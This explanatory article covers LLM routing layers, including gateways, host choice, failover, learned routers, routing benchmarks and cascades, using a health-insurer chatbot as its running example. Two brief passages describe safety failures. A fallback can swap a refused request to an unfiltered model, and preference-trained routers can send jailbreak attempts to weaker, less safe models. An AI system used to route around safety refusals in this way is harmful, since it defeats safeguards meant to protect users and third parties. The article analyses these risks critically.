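# Model routing across AI vendors as a reliability and safety layer

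## What a routing layer does between an application and its models

A model routing layer is software that sits between an application and the artificial intelligence (AI) models it uses. The application sends each request to the layer, which picks a model, forwards the request and returns the answer. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and generate text in reply. They come from competing developers, called *vendors*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Businesses install a routing layer because models differ widely in price and ability, because any one vendor's service sometimes goes down, and because a wrong answer matters much more for some requests than others.

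An application sends all its requests through the *gateway*. *What is an AI gateway?*, a guide from Langfuse, which sells monitoring tools and its own gateway, describes a proxy that accepts requests at one address in one format and translates each for the vendor that will receive it. The gateway also holds the access keys, enforces budgets and keeps logs. The *router*, inside the gateway, chooses a model for each request from the *model pool*, the set of models available to it. A business can run all this on its own servers or rent it from an *intermediary*, a company such as OpenRouter that forwards requests to models it does not develop. Many applications don't need this layer. Langfuse advises a single team with one vendor and moderate traffic to skip the gateway, since it adds a network hop and one more system that can fail.

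### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer asks a health insurer's chatbot whether her policy covers physiotherapy after a knee operation. The application first searches the insurer's documents for her policy terms and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This search happens before the routing layer chooses a model, and it limits what routing can achieve, because if the search returns last year's terms, every model in the pool will receive the wrong terms.

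The gateway receives the prompt, checks that the application is allowed to make the call and has budget left, and applies the insurer's data rules, which might restrict medical details to certain vendors.

Next comes the choice of model. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing methods, write the router's task as a small optimization problem. For a request $q$ and a pool of models $\mathcal{M}$, the router picks

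$$\mathcal{R}(q) = \arg\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} s(q, M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_M(q) < B$$

where $s(q, M)$ is a score for model $M$'s answer, such as its accuracy, $C_M(q)$ is the cost of calling that model and $B$ is the budget. The difficulty is that nobody knows $s(q, M)$ before the model has answered, so the router has to work from an estimate. The estimate can be as crude as a line of configuration that sends all coverage questions to one model, or it can come from a learned router, a small program that engineers train on past requests and results.

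Once a model is chosen, there is often still a choice of which company runs it. A *host* is a company that runs a model on its own servers, and when a vendor publishes a model's parameters (an "open-weight" model), any number of companies can host it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 hosts each for two DeepSeek models in late 2025, using data from AI Ping, a routing service where several of them work. Hosts of the same model differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. *Forty Questions* (2026), an audit of hosts on OpenRouter, found that prices for one model varied by up to a factor of thirty. Hosts also declared different numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Running a model at lower precision costs less but can change its answers.

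Li and colleagues describe choosing a host in two steps. The gateway first rules out every host that is down, does not support the request's format or cannot handle its length. It then compares the remaining hosts on waiting time, price, speed and risk. The insurer's prompt contains pages of policy terms, so the first step rules out a host with a short text limit, however cheap it is.

Once the chosen model produces an answer, such as "Yes, your policy covers up to 20 sessions," the insurer can check it before the chatbot shows it to the customer. A program could test whether the answer cites a clause that appears in the retrieved terms, or a second model could compare the answer with those terms. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) suggests building production systems around three stages: a lightweight router before the first model,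 a verifier that estimates the quality of that model's answer, and a policy that accepts the answer, refines it, rejects it or passes the request to a stronger model. The insurer might add a human employee as a last resort.

*Failover* is automatic switching to another host or model after an error, a timeout or an outage. A *fallback* is the model that answers when the requested one is blocked or unavailable. OpenRouter switches hosts for the same model by default, but it switches models only if the customer has listed substitutes. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the triggers for switching models include downtime, rate limits (caps on requests per minute), prompts that exceed the model's length limit, and refusals on moderation grounds.

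All of this depends on the gateway recognizing a failure, which is difficult because failed calls can look successful. Li and colleagues found hosts that returned status code 200, which means success, with an empty reply or an error message inside the reply. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, explains that when safety filters on Claude 5 models decline a request, the reply can be a normal response with a refusal marker in it. If the model wrongly tells the customer that her treatment is covered, the gateway receives no error signal. OpenRouter warns its users that a bad answer with a success code never triggers a fallback, and that they must validate answers themselves.

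Last, the gateway writes a log entry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard from an open project for software monitoring, has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that responded. It also has fields for the provider, the error type, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that vendors bill for). The provider field may not name the company that served the model, because OpenTelemetry allows the logging software to record its best guess.

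The standard makes recording the prompt and the answer optional, because they are likely to contain personal data. The insurer needs that text to establish what the chatbot told the customer about her physiotherapy, but keeping it means storing medical information in the log. Even a full gateway log covers only the traffic through the gateway. As Langfuse points out, the log does not show why the application made the request, so an engineer who wants to know how last year's terms got into the prompt also needs records from the application.

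### One vendor's models or several vendors'

Some routing happens within a single vendor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user on the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro continues automatically on GPT-5.6. Anthropic offers developers a setting that retries a declined request on another Claude model, which Anthropic selects according to the reason for the refusal. Inspect ignores its version of this setting when Claude runs on Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure, so the same request can get an answer on one host and a refusal on another.

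Other routers choose among models from competing vendors. Microsoft's *model-router* selects from a pool that includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and the customer can narrow the pool.

The main reason to use several vendors is that their failures may be less closely linked. Two models from one vendor are likely to share servers, account systems and much of their training data, so one fault can stop both or lead both to the same wrong answer. But models from different vendors can still share dependencies. For example, Microsoft's router runs on Azure, so a customer who uses it depends on Azure whichever vendor's model answers.

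Routing across vendors also creates compatibility and privacy problems. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's request format for a given model, compared with 3.6 for Anthropic's, so an application that relies on the rarer format has far fewer hosts to choose from. Each vendor added to the insurer's pool may also be another company that receives customers' medical questions.

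### Before an answer, after an answer, or in parallel

The router in the insurer's example picked a model before any answer existed. This is the fastest arrangement and needs only one model call, but the choice can be based only on the request and existing information about the models. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), the basic limit of one-step routers is that they can choose from a broad pool but cannot revise the choice after the model has generated its answer. If the router misclassifies a hard question as easy, the question stays with the model it first chose.

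A *cascade* calls a cheap model first, then applies a *deferral rule* to decide whether to accept the answer or pass the request to a later, usually stronger, model. Inspecting the first answer gives the system much better evidence than it had before the call, but when it escalates, it pays for two answers and the customer waits for both. Conventional cascades also try models in a fixed order, whereas RLCascadeRouter chooses after each answer whether to stop or call any model it has not yet tried.

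The third arrangement sends the same request to several models at once and then votes on the answers, picks the best or merges them. LLM-Blender, a 2023 system that Moslem and Kelleher describe, compares the candidate answers in pairs, ranks them, and has another model fuse the top ones into a single reply. *SWRouter* (2026) gives the usual reason for consulting several models or drawing several answers, which is that combining them evens out individual errors. Varangot-Reille and colleagues exclude such methods from their definition of routing because the methods pursue performance without a limit on cost. In practice, these methods still belong to the same layer, because a gateway that sends requests in parallel has to manage them.

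Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per answer, a strong one costs 10 cents, and 30% of requests end up with the strong model. Ignoring the cost of checking answers, a router that chooses a model in advance costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 cents per request on average. A cascade always gets the cheap answer first, so it costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents. Asking both models every time costs 11 cents. For the extra 0.3 cents, the cascade can base its decision on an actual answer, which seems worthwhile as long as the deferral rule is good at spotting wrong answers. If the rule is poor, the cascade costs more than the router and still lets errors through.

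### Routing inside a single model

"Routing" also means something quite different inside some individual models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, certain layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the mechanism. For every token at each of these layers, the model multiplies its internal representation of the token by a matrix of learned weights, which produces one score per expert. The experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores.

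These experts are fragments of one network, and none of them could answer the insurer's customer alone. *Experts are all you need* (2025) notes that developers train them together with the mechanism that selects them. *ScoutRoute* (2026) explains that this is why developers cannot simply move the mechanism to a pool of models that different companies trained separately. Both kinds of routing can happen in the same request. Moslem and Kelleher summarize experiments with the router RouteLLM in which the pool consisted of GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral is itself a mixture-of-experts model, but the gateway treats it as one model in the pool.

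### Lower cost, higher availability, and fewer wrong or harmful answers

Descriptions of routing layers often conflate three aims: spending less per request, increasing availability (the share of requests that get an answer), and reducing the number of answers that are wrong or help someone do damage. A layer can do well on any of these while making another worse.

Li and colleagues calculated from price lists that choosing among hosts of the model Qwen3-32B would cut the bill for about 1.5 million requests from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan, a saving of 37.8%. They state that this does not establish that the cheaper hosts' answers were equally good. For an insurer, quality probably matters more than the saving, because the two possible routing mistakes are so unequal. Moslem and Kelleher observe that sending an easy request to a strong model wastes some money and time, whereas sending a hard one to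 a weak model risks a wrong answer. They add that most routing methods combine error and cost into a single score, which hides this difference.

A fallback can raise availability while making answers worse. If the insurer's usual model goes down and a weaker one takes over, uptime stays high even if more customers get wrong information about their cover. The conflict is sharper with refusals. OpenRouter lists a moderation refusal among the failures that a fallback can repair, and suggests an unfiltered model as the substitute. That is reasonable if the filter blocked a harmless question about surgery, but if the filter was right, the fallback has bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic's automatic retry is more cautious because some categories of request have no recommended substitute, so the refusal stands.

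A check that reduces errors can also reduce availability, because it is one more thing that has to work. Suppose the model and the checker are each available 99% of the time and fail independently. If the insurer shows no answer without a check, the pair is available 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of the time. Two interchangeable hosts with the same 99% availability would reach 99.99%, since service stops only when both fail at once. The gateway can also fail. OpenRouter reports that a database outage took down its routing layer for roughly 50 minutes in August 2025.

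A router also needs to distinguish wrong answers from harmful ones. A small model may find it easy to help with insurance fraud, so a router that judges only difficulty would send the request to one. Moslem and Kelleher cite a benchmark, DSC, in which routers trained on human preferences sorted requests by category and sent some jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to weaker, less safe models. *Risk routing* chooses the model by how much harm a bad or misused answer could do. Microsoft's router has three modes, Quality, Cost and Balanced, and none of them is a setting for risk.

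Even a router's plain accuracy has to be judged against a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is the *best fixed model*, the single model that does best on average, used for every request. A router that cannot beat it adds complexity, and its only benefit is whatever money it saves. The ceiling is the *oracle*, an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers well if the pool contains one. An insurer that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss that some groups get worse answers than others. Moslem and Kelleher warn that if hard requests come disproportionately from speakers of underrepresented languages, a router that saves money with small models will give those people worse answers, even if nobody intended it.

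## Choosing a model before any model answers

A router that chooses in advance has to predict how well each model would answer and decide how much a better answer is worth. The standard rule does both at once. For a request $x$, the router picks the model

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_{m}\,\big[\hat{q}(x,m) - \lambda\, c(m)\big]$$

where $\hat{q}(x,m)$ is the predicted quality of model $m$'s answer, usually the probability that it is correct, $c(m)$ is the price of a call, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the business sets. A hard budget excludes an expensive model however good it is. Under this rule an expensive model can still win if the predicted gain justifies the price.

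### Three models, two requests

Suppose the health insurer's pool has a small, a medium and a large model. One customer asks for the helpline's opening hours. Another asks whether her policy covers physiotherapy after a second knee operation, when the first took place before the policy began. The router predicts these chances of a correct answer:

| Model | Price per answer | Opening hours | Second knee operation |
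|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 cents | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 1 cent | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Large | 5 cents | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With $\lambda = 0.05$, each cent of price takes 0.05 off a model's score. On the knee question the small model scores 0.50 − 0.005 = 0.495, the medium one 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 and the large one 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The medium model wins, although the large one is more likely to be right. Other weights give other choices:

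| $\lambda$ | Opening hours go to | Knee question goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Large | Large |
| 0.01 | Medium | Large |
| 0.05 | Small | Medium |
| 0.3 | Small | Small |

The weight $\lambda$ is easier to set when it is converted to the dollar value of a correct answer. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the router will spend up to one extra cent to raise the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, which makes a correct answer worth 20 cents. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a correct answer is worth a dollar.

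The rule depends on accurate predictions. If the router wrongly assigned the small model a 0.80 chance of answering the knee question correctly, then at $\lambda = 0.05$ the small model would have the highest score, 0.795, and the customer would get her answer from a model that is wrong half the time.

### Where the predictions come from

A hand-written rule requires some knowledge of the traffic and preferably a few test questions for each kind of request, but no training data. Moslem and Kelleher list the signals of difficulty that such rules use, including text length, rare words and complex syntax. These signals are easy to compute but crude. The knee question could be a dozen words long and still depend on an exclusion clause that a small model misreads.

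Other routers look up similar past requests using *embeddings*, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A nearest-neighbour router stores past requests and which models answered each one correctly. For each new request, it finds the closest stored ones and averages each model's results on them. Avengers-Pro, a research router from 2025, sorts the stored requests into 64 clusters and keeps each model's average results for each cluster. Neither method requires training a new neural network, and adding a model to the pool means running it on the stored requests and scoring its answers.

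Building the record is the expensive part, because every model has to answer every stored request. Ordinary logs can't replace it, because they show only how well the model that received each request answered it. If the insurer has always sent its hard questions to the large model, the logs will make that model look worse than it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe one statistical method for correcting this.

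Similar meaning also doesn't guarantee similar difficulty. A question about a first knee operation and one about a second have nearly the same embedding, but only one of them involves the exclusion clause. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a nearest-neighbour router on requests that only a few models in the pool could answer. The router picked a model that answered correctly for 33% to 48% of these requests, depending on the benchmark.

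RouteLLM, a research system from 2024, instead learned mainly from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Its training data also included comparisons judged by an LLM, which, according to Moslem and Kelleher, improved the router substantially. RouteLLM chooses between a strong model and a weak one. A classifier estimates the probability that the strong model would win the comparison, and the request goes to the strong model if that probability exceeds a threshold, which serves the same purpose as $\lambda$.

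Votes are much easier to collect than verified answers, but they record which answer people liked. A customer may well prefer a friendly "yes, you're covered" to a correct answer full of conditions. Meta-Router, a later system, uses votes but corrects for this bias. RouteLLM is also designed for only two models, so it can't identify a third, cheap model that is excellent at one kind of request.

All of these routers learn from a fixed record, which goes out of date as models and customers change. A *contextual bandit* can keep learning while in use. As *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains, a bandit receives a context, takes one action and gets feedback only for that action. For a router, the context is the request and the action is the choice of model. If the router sends the knee question to the medium model, it learns nothing about how the large one would have done.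 It therefore has to try models it doesn't currently favour, and some customers will get worse answers.

Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe a commercial router of this kind, which their company, Continuum AI, built. OrcaRouter turns each request into 424 numbers. An embedding supplies 384 of them, and the other 40 describe things like length and formatting. For each model $m$ the router computes

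$$s_m(x) = x^\top \hat{\theta}_m + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_m^{-1} x}$$

The first term is a linear prediction of the reward from choosing that model. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_m$ summarizes the requests that the model has already handled, so the bonus is large when the model has little experience with requests like this one. After each answer, the router updates the chosen model's entry with the reward it observed:

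$$r = 1.0\,g - 0.4\,\tilde{c} - 0.3\,\tilde{\ell} - p$$

Here $g$ is the quality of the answer, $\tilde{c}$ its cost and $\tilde{\ell}$ the waiting time, all scaled from 0 to 1. The penalty $p$ is 0.5 if a rate limit blocked the call and 0.3 if the output had the wrong format. This is the quality-minus-cost rule with added terms for waiting time and the penalty, except that the router learns the total directly.

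Getting $g$ for live requests is difficult. Bao and colleagues suggest an automatic validator, a model acting as judge, or feedback from users. None of these would be easy for the insurer. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she is covered, she will probably rate the answer highly, and the router will learn to repeat the mistake.

### Ten routing methods on the same questions

For years each research team tested its router on its own questions with its own pool of models, so the reported gains were hard to compare. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on one benchmark, with 21 datasets and 33 models. The benchmark has 391,645 instances, each of which is one model's scored answer to one prompt. The abstract rounds this number up to "over 400K." Collecting the instances cost $2,772 in fees and took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, which gives some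 idea of what a full record would cost a business.

The benchmark has two pools. One contains 20 small open-weight models of similar size, and tests whether a router can exploit their different strengths. The other contains 13 flagship models with very different prices. The methods learned from 70% of the prompts and faced the remaining 30%, and the researchers repeated this with five random splits. Average accuracy came out as follows:

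| Policy | 20 small models | 13 flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best fixed model | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
| Most accurate router | 71.9% (Avengers) | 68.6% (Avengers-Pro) |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

With the small models, four of the five methods scored between 70.3% and 71.9%. The best of them, Avengers, uses clustering and trains no neural network. Methods that use an embedding model performed about as well with a weaker one. Adding models to the pool brought smaller and smaller gains, and a few well-chosen models performed better than a larger random selection.

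Results varied more when routers chose among flagship models. Avengers-Pro could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, or exceed it by about 4% in relative terms. But HybridLLM, which routes by predicted difficulty, and FrugalGPT, a cascade, scored only 57.6% and 59.7%, well below the accuracy of sending every query to GPT-5.

OpenRouter's automatic router did worse still, averaging 49.7% on the nine datasets it could run. On the same nine, based on the benchmark's figures for each dataset, GPT-5 averaged 65.6% and a random choice among the 13 flagship models averaged 55.0%. OpenRouter's pool included GPT-5, so the router could have matched GPT-5's score by choosing it every time. However, the pool also contained many small, cheap models, and the researchers couldn't configure it. The pool dates from December 2025 and may have changed since. Li, Zhang and colleagues write of "commercial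 routers", but OpenRouter's is the only one they tested.

### Missing the model that would have been right

Even the best routers on LLMRouterBench finished 17 to 20 points below the oracle. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to *model-recall failure*, meaning that some model in the pool would answer correctly but the router doesn't pick it. The failure is most common when few models are right. At most three of the 20 small models answered correctly on 410 of their test questions (11.9%). On these questions, Avengers picked a correct model only 24.6% of the time and EmbedLLM, another leading router, 23.2%, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

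*The Routing Plateau*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. On hard questions, roughly those that at most 30% of the models in the pool could answer, the routers chose models in nearly the same proportions as on all questions, even though the correct answers came from a wider spread of models. These questions made up between 9% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle.

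This also explains why such different designs score so similarly. The top five methods, including the plain nearest-neighbour router, were on average 0.22 percentage points apart. Two leading routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of requests and still have almost the same accuracy, because one router's gains on some questions roughly cancelled its losses on others.

More training helped only a little. The researchers expanded one training set from 23,027 requests to 302,371, used a larger embedding model and retrained it for routing. Together these steps raised the accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points on average, but left them about 13 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and larger embedding model but no retraining did just as well. Lu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the request alone may not carry enough information, and that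 routers may need to see at least part of a model's attempt.

I would be wary of reading the whole gap as lost opportunity, though.

The oracle gets credit whenever any model is right, including by luck. On LLMRouterBench's two emotion-labelling datasets, the best small model scores 40% and 56%, while the oracle scores 76% and 88%. With 20 models choosing from a short list of labels, one will often pick the right label by chance, and no router can predict which. Lu, Zhang and colleagues checked for one kind of luck by drawing ten answers from each model and taking the majority result, which lowered the oracle's score on one benchmark only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But this check would miss a model that consistently picks the right label for no good reason. The best score a router could achieve is therefore somewhat below the oracle's, and nobody has measured by how much.

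### RouterArena and the effect of the pool

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, built a public leaderboard that tests routers as finished systems, each with its own pool. Their 8,400 questions come from 23 datasets and cover 44 subject categories modelled on a library classification. The main score combines accuracy $A$ with a cost score $C$:

$$S = \frac{(1+\beta)\,A\,C}{\beta A + C}, \qquad C = \frac{\log_2 200 - \log_2 c}{\log_2 200 - \log_2 0.0044}$$

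where $c$ is the cost in dollars of 1,000 requests and $\beta$ is 0.1. The low $\beta$ gives accuracy most of the weight, and the logarithm means that each doubling of the price takes the same amount off $C$.

The paper ranks 12 routers. MIRT-BERT, a research router, had the best main score, with Microsoft's second and GPT-5's built-in router fifth. Not Diamond, a commercial router with access to over 60 models, came last overall because it often chose expensive ones. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty but cost much more. Most routers got over 89% of the easy questions right but often under 10% of the hard ones, and all fell short of the oracle. Many sent so many questions to the strongest model in their pool that they cost about as much as using that model alone. CARROT and vLLM Semantic Router did better, cutting costs by roughly 35% while losing less than 2% of accuracy.

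A router's rank depends heavily on the pool of models it can choose from. The nearest-neighbour router came 11th of 12 on RouterArena's main score, but was near the top on every benchmark in *The Routing Plateau*. RouterArena's version could choose only from older models such as GPT-4, early Claude models and Llama 2. Li, Zhang and colleagues criticize RouterArena for this because a weak pool makes a good router look bad. *Who Routes the Router* finds related weaknesses in router benchmarks generally, including unbalanced pools, narrow tasks and oversimplified scoring.

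On May 20, 2026, OrcaRouter was second on the leaderboard with a score of 72.08. It answered 75.5% of questions correctly at $1.00 per 1,000 requests. DeepSeek-chat, the best fixed model in its pool, answered 70.3% correctly at $0.10 and scored 70.31. OrcaRouter scored higher because it got about 53 more answers right per 1,000, even though it cost ten times as much. Each extra correct answer cost 1.7 cents, a price an insurer would probably accept. The oracle for the same pool scored 80.72.

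The result is only weak evidence about learning from live feedback, because the company froze the router during the test. Versions that started without a full record of every model's answers scored between 69.8 and 70.7, about the same as DeepSeek-chat alone. Bao and colleagues also found that rewording a request changed the choice of model in 16.7% of cases, because the top models' scores were so close. A tie-breaking rule that favours the generally better model reduced this to 2.4% but lost about 0.86 points. OrcaRouter scored 22.62 out of 100 on RouterArena's own robustness test, which also uses typos and synonyms. That suggests far more switching than the company's figure, and Bao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

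### How much of the gap is task type

If routers mainly learn broad patterns, a simple table might work as well. Lee tested this in August 2026 with 14 recent models and 98 questions, each in English, Korean and Hindi (294 in total), and reported the results in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026). The questions cover seven task types, including maths, coding and tool use. Lee ran every model on every question twice and counted a question as correct only if both answers were right.

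The best fixed model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274, so routing could gain at most 29 more correct answers. Using the best model for each task type gained 21 of those. Also choosing by language gained two more, and five of the remaining six were coding questions. Lee finally adopted a table that assigns cheaper models in near-ties. Routing with this table got 262 questions right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for Opus.

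These numbers probably overstate how well the table works. Lee used the same questions to choose its entries and to score it, with only 14 questions for each combination of task and language. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the table may reflect quirks of those datasets. The measurements were noisy too, with 5.37% of the right-or-wrong results changing between two identical runs, although Lee had set the models to vary as little as possible. The baseline was also unstable, since five different models came out best under ten ways of scoring. Every claimed gain from routing depends on that baseline, and the same problem can bias tests of safety.

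In LLMRouterBench, choosing the best model for each dataset closes only about 22% of the gap between the best fixed model and the oracle for the small models, and 16% for the flagships, compared with 72% in Lee's test. Lee's questions were easier for the pool, with Opus getting 83% right, which left fewer cases where only one unexpected model succeeds. So the claim in Lee's title doesn't hold in general. But the two tests do support a narrower claim, that sorting requests by type captures most of what current routers achieve. The insurer could start with a table that assigns a model to each of its request types, test it on held-back questions, and buy a learned router only if it beats the table.

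### What the router optimizes

At $\lambda = 0.05$, the router values a correct answer at 20 cents for each of the insurer's two customers. A wrong answer about opening hours means someone has to make a phone call, while one about the knee operation could leave a customer with a bill for thousands of dollars. The rule treats these errors as equal unless someone adds an estimate of harm, as risk routing does.

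The benchmarks also don't measure how much damage an error does. LLMRouterBench averages accuracy over datasets, and Lee scored each answer as right or wrong. OrcaRouter's reward separately penalizes rate limits and bad formatting but not the damage from an error, although an operator could build such a penalty into the quality score. If 50 of the insurer's next 1,000 requests are about coverage, a router that gets only those 50 wrong will score 95%, the same as one that gets only 50 questions about opening hours wrong.

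## Escalating from a cheaper model to a stronger one

A router that chooses a model in advance bases its choice on the request alone, while a cascade also uses the cheap model's answer. The cascade scores that answer to estimate whether it is right. The deferral rule accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold and otherwise escalates the request to a stronger model. A longer cascade repeats the scoring after every model except the last, whose answer is always accepted.

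Engineers used cascades in image recognition long before LLMs existed. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought the idea to commercial language models. Its system learns from labelled examples which models to call, in what order and with what score thresholds, to maximize the number of correct answers within a budget. DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any in the pool, scores each answer from 0 to 1, using the request and the answer as input.

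In one test, a cascade of models had to infer from news headlines which way the price of gold was moving. It sent each headline first to GPT-J, a small open model, and kept the answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to J1-L, from the vendor AI21, and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. Only the remaining headlines went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate.

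That result doesn't hold in every setting. Chen and colleagues trained a separate cascade for each narrow task, and FrugalGPT did much worse than GPT-5 on LLMRouterBench's mixed questions.

### A cascade in numbers

Suppose the insurer's cheap model costs $0.002 per answer and is right 80% of the time, while its strong model costs $0.020 and is right 92% of the time. The deferral rule escalates 25% of requests. The cheap model is right on 92% of the requests that the rule keeps, and the strong model is right on 80% of those it receives. Then

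$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75 \times 0.92 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.89$$

$$\text{cost} = 0.002 + 0.25 \times 0.020 = \$0.007$$

| Policy | Right answers | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | 80% | $0.002 |
| Escalate a random 25% | 83% | $0.007 |
| Cascade | 89% | $0.007 |
| Always the strong model | 92% | $0.020 |

Escalating by score is six percentage points more accurate than escalating at random, which costs the same and gets 83% right. The cascade costs about a third as much as the strong model but is three points less accurate. The loss comes entirely from the requests it doesn't escalate, where the cheap model is right 92% of the time and the strong model would have been right 96% of the time.

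The strong model scores only 80% on escalated requests because the rule sends it the hard ones. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, warn against using a model's overall accuracy in this calculation. Here that mistake would give 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 92%, and the insurer would wrongly believe that it was saving money without losing accuracy.

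Whether the three points matter depends on what a right answer is worth. Always using the strong model costs an extra 1.3 cents per request and gets three more requests right in every hundred, or about 43 cents per extra right answer. If the insurer values a right answer at 20 cents, it should prefer the cascade. It should skip the cheap model for coverage questions, where an error costs far more.

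The same reasoning applies to each escalation. The insurer has already paid for the cheap model's answer and can't recover that money, so Elbakoury and colleagues compare the expected gain from escalating with the full price of the next call plus any further checking. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, a 2-cent call has to raise the chance of being right by at least ten percentage points. In the example, escalation raises accuracy from 44% to 80% on the requests the rule escalates, and would raise it by only four points on the rest.

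A two-model cascade saves money only if the share of the cheaper model's answers it accepts exceeds the ratio of the cheaper model's price to the stronger model's, which here is 10%. Below that, sending every request straight to the stronger model would cost the insurer less, and customers whose requests now escalate would no longer wait for two answers. A cascade that starts out accepting 75% is well above the threshold, but the share can fall as the traffic changes.

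### Scores for judging an answer

The cheapest scores use *token probabilities*. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token it picks. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compares several ways of condensing these into one number, including the geometric mean over the $L$ tokens of the answer,

$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L}$$

and the lowest single probability. Suppose an answer about physiotherapy has 20 tokens. Nineteen have probability 0.99, and one, the number of sessions covered, has 0.40. The geometric mean is 0.95, which looks safe, while the minimum is 0.40. But the minimum would be just as low if the model had wavered between two harmless synonyms.

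Using token probabilities requires no extra model call, but the host has to return them. Bouchard wanted the 15 most likely tokens at each position, but the company hosting the Llama models returned only five.

Another score is agreement between repeated answers. The system asks the same question several times and escalates if the answers differ. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) uses this method with a single small model, adapting an earlier system that compared answers from several models. Generating five answers instead of one, at $0.002 each, would raise the cost of the example cascade from $0.007 to $0.015, which removes more than half of the saving. Repetition also can't expose an error that the model makes every time, as it might if the prompt contained last year's policy terms.

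The system can also ask the model how confident it is. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* describes AutoMix, a cascade in which the small model verifies its own answer after seeing a few examples of verification. This is simple to set up, but a model that misread an exclusion clause may well misread it again when it checks its answer.

A separate verifier avoids some of that problem. It can be a small trained model like FrugalGPT's, a large model acting as judge, possibly from another vendor, or an ordinary program. Programs are cheap to run and predictable, but they often check the wrong thing. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a model extracts a date, an account number and a total from an invoice. A program can confirm that all three are present and properly formatted, but a wrong account number in the right format will still pass.

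One recommended measure is the *false-accept rate*, the share of the cheap model's wrong answers that the escalation rule accepts. In the worked example, the cheap model gets 200 of every 1,000 requests wrong. The rule escalates 140 of these and accepts the other 60, a false-accept rate of 30%. It also escalates 110 requests that the cheap model had answered correctly.

A score can be perfectly *calibrated* and still be useless for choosing which answers to escalate. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and whose answers all get a score of 0.90. The score is calibrated because 90% of the answers with that score are right, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. If the strong model is right 99% of the time and the business wants 98% accuracy, it has to send 89% of requests to the strong model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much as the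 cheap one, routing cuts the bill by only about a tenth.

This score does not reliably rank right answers above wrong ones, which is the ability AUROC measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the score in the worked example only sorted answers into "keep" and "escalate", its AUROC would be 0.78. Real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 in the best two-model cascades that Bouchard found, so the example is on the optimistic side.

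### When a cascade beats both models

A cascade is more accurate than its strong model alone if the cheap model does better than the strong model would have on the requests that are not escalated. In the worked example, the cheap model would need to be right on more than 96% of those requests. This is possible only if the strong model sometimes fails where the cheap one succeeds and the score can be used to identify those cases.

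Elbakoury and colleagues illustrate this with two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. Splitting requests between them in any proportion gives 50% accuracy. A perfect checker would keep the first model's right answers and send the rest to the second model, which would get half of them right, for a total accuracy of 75%.

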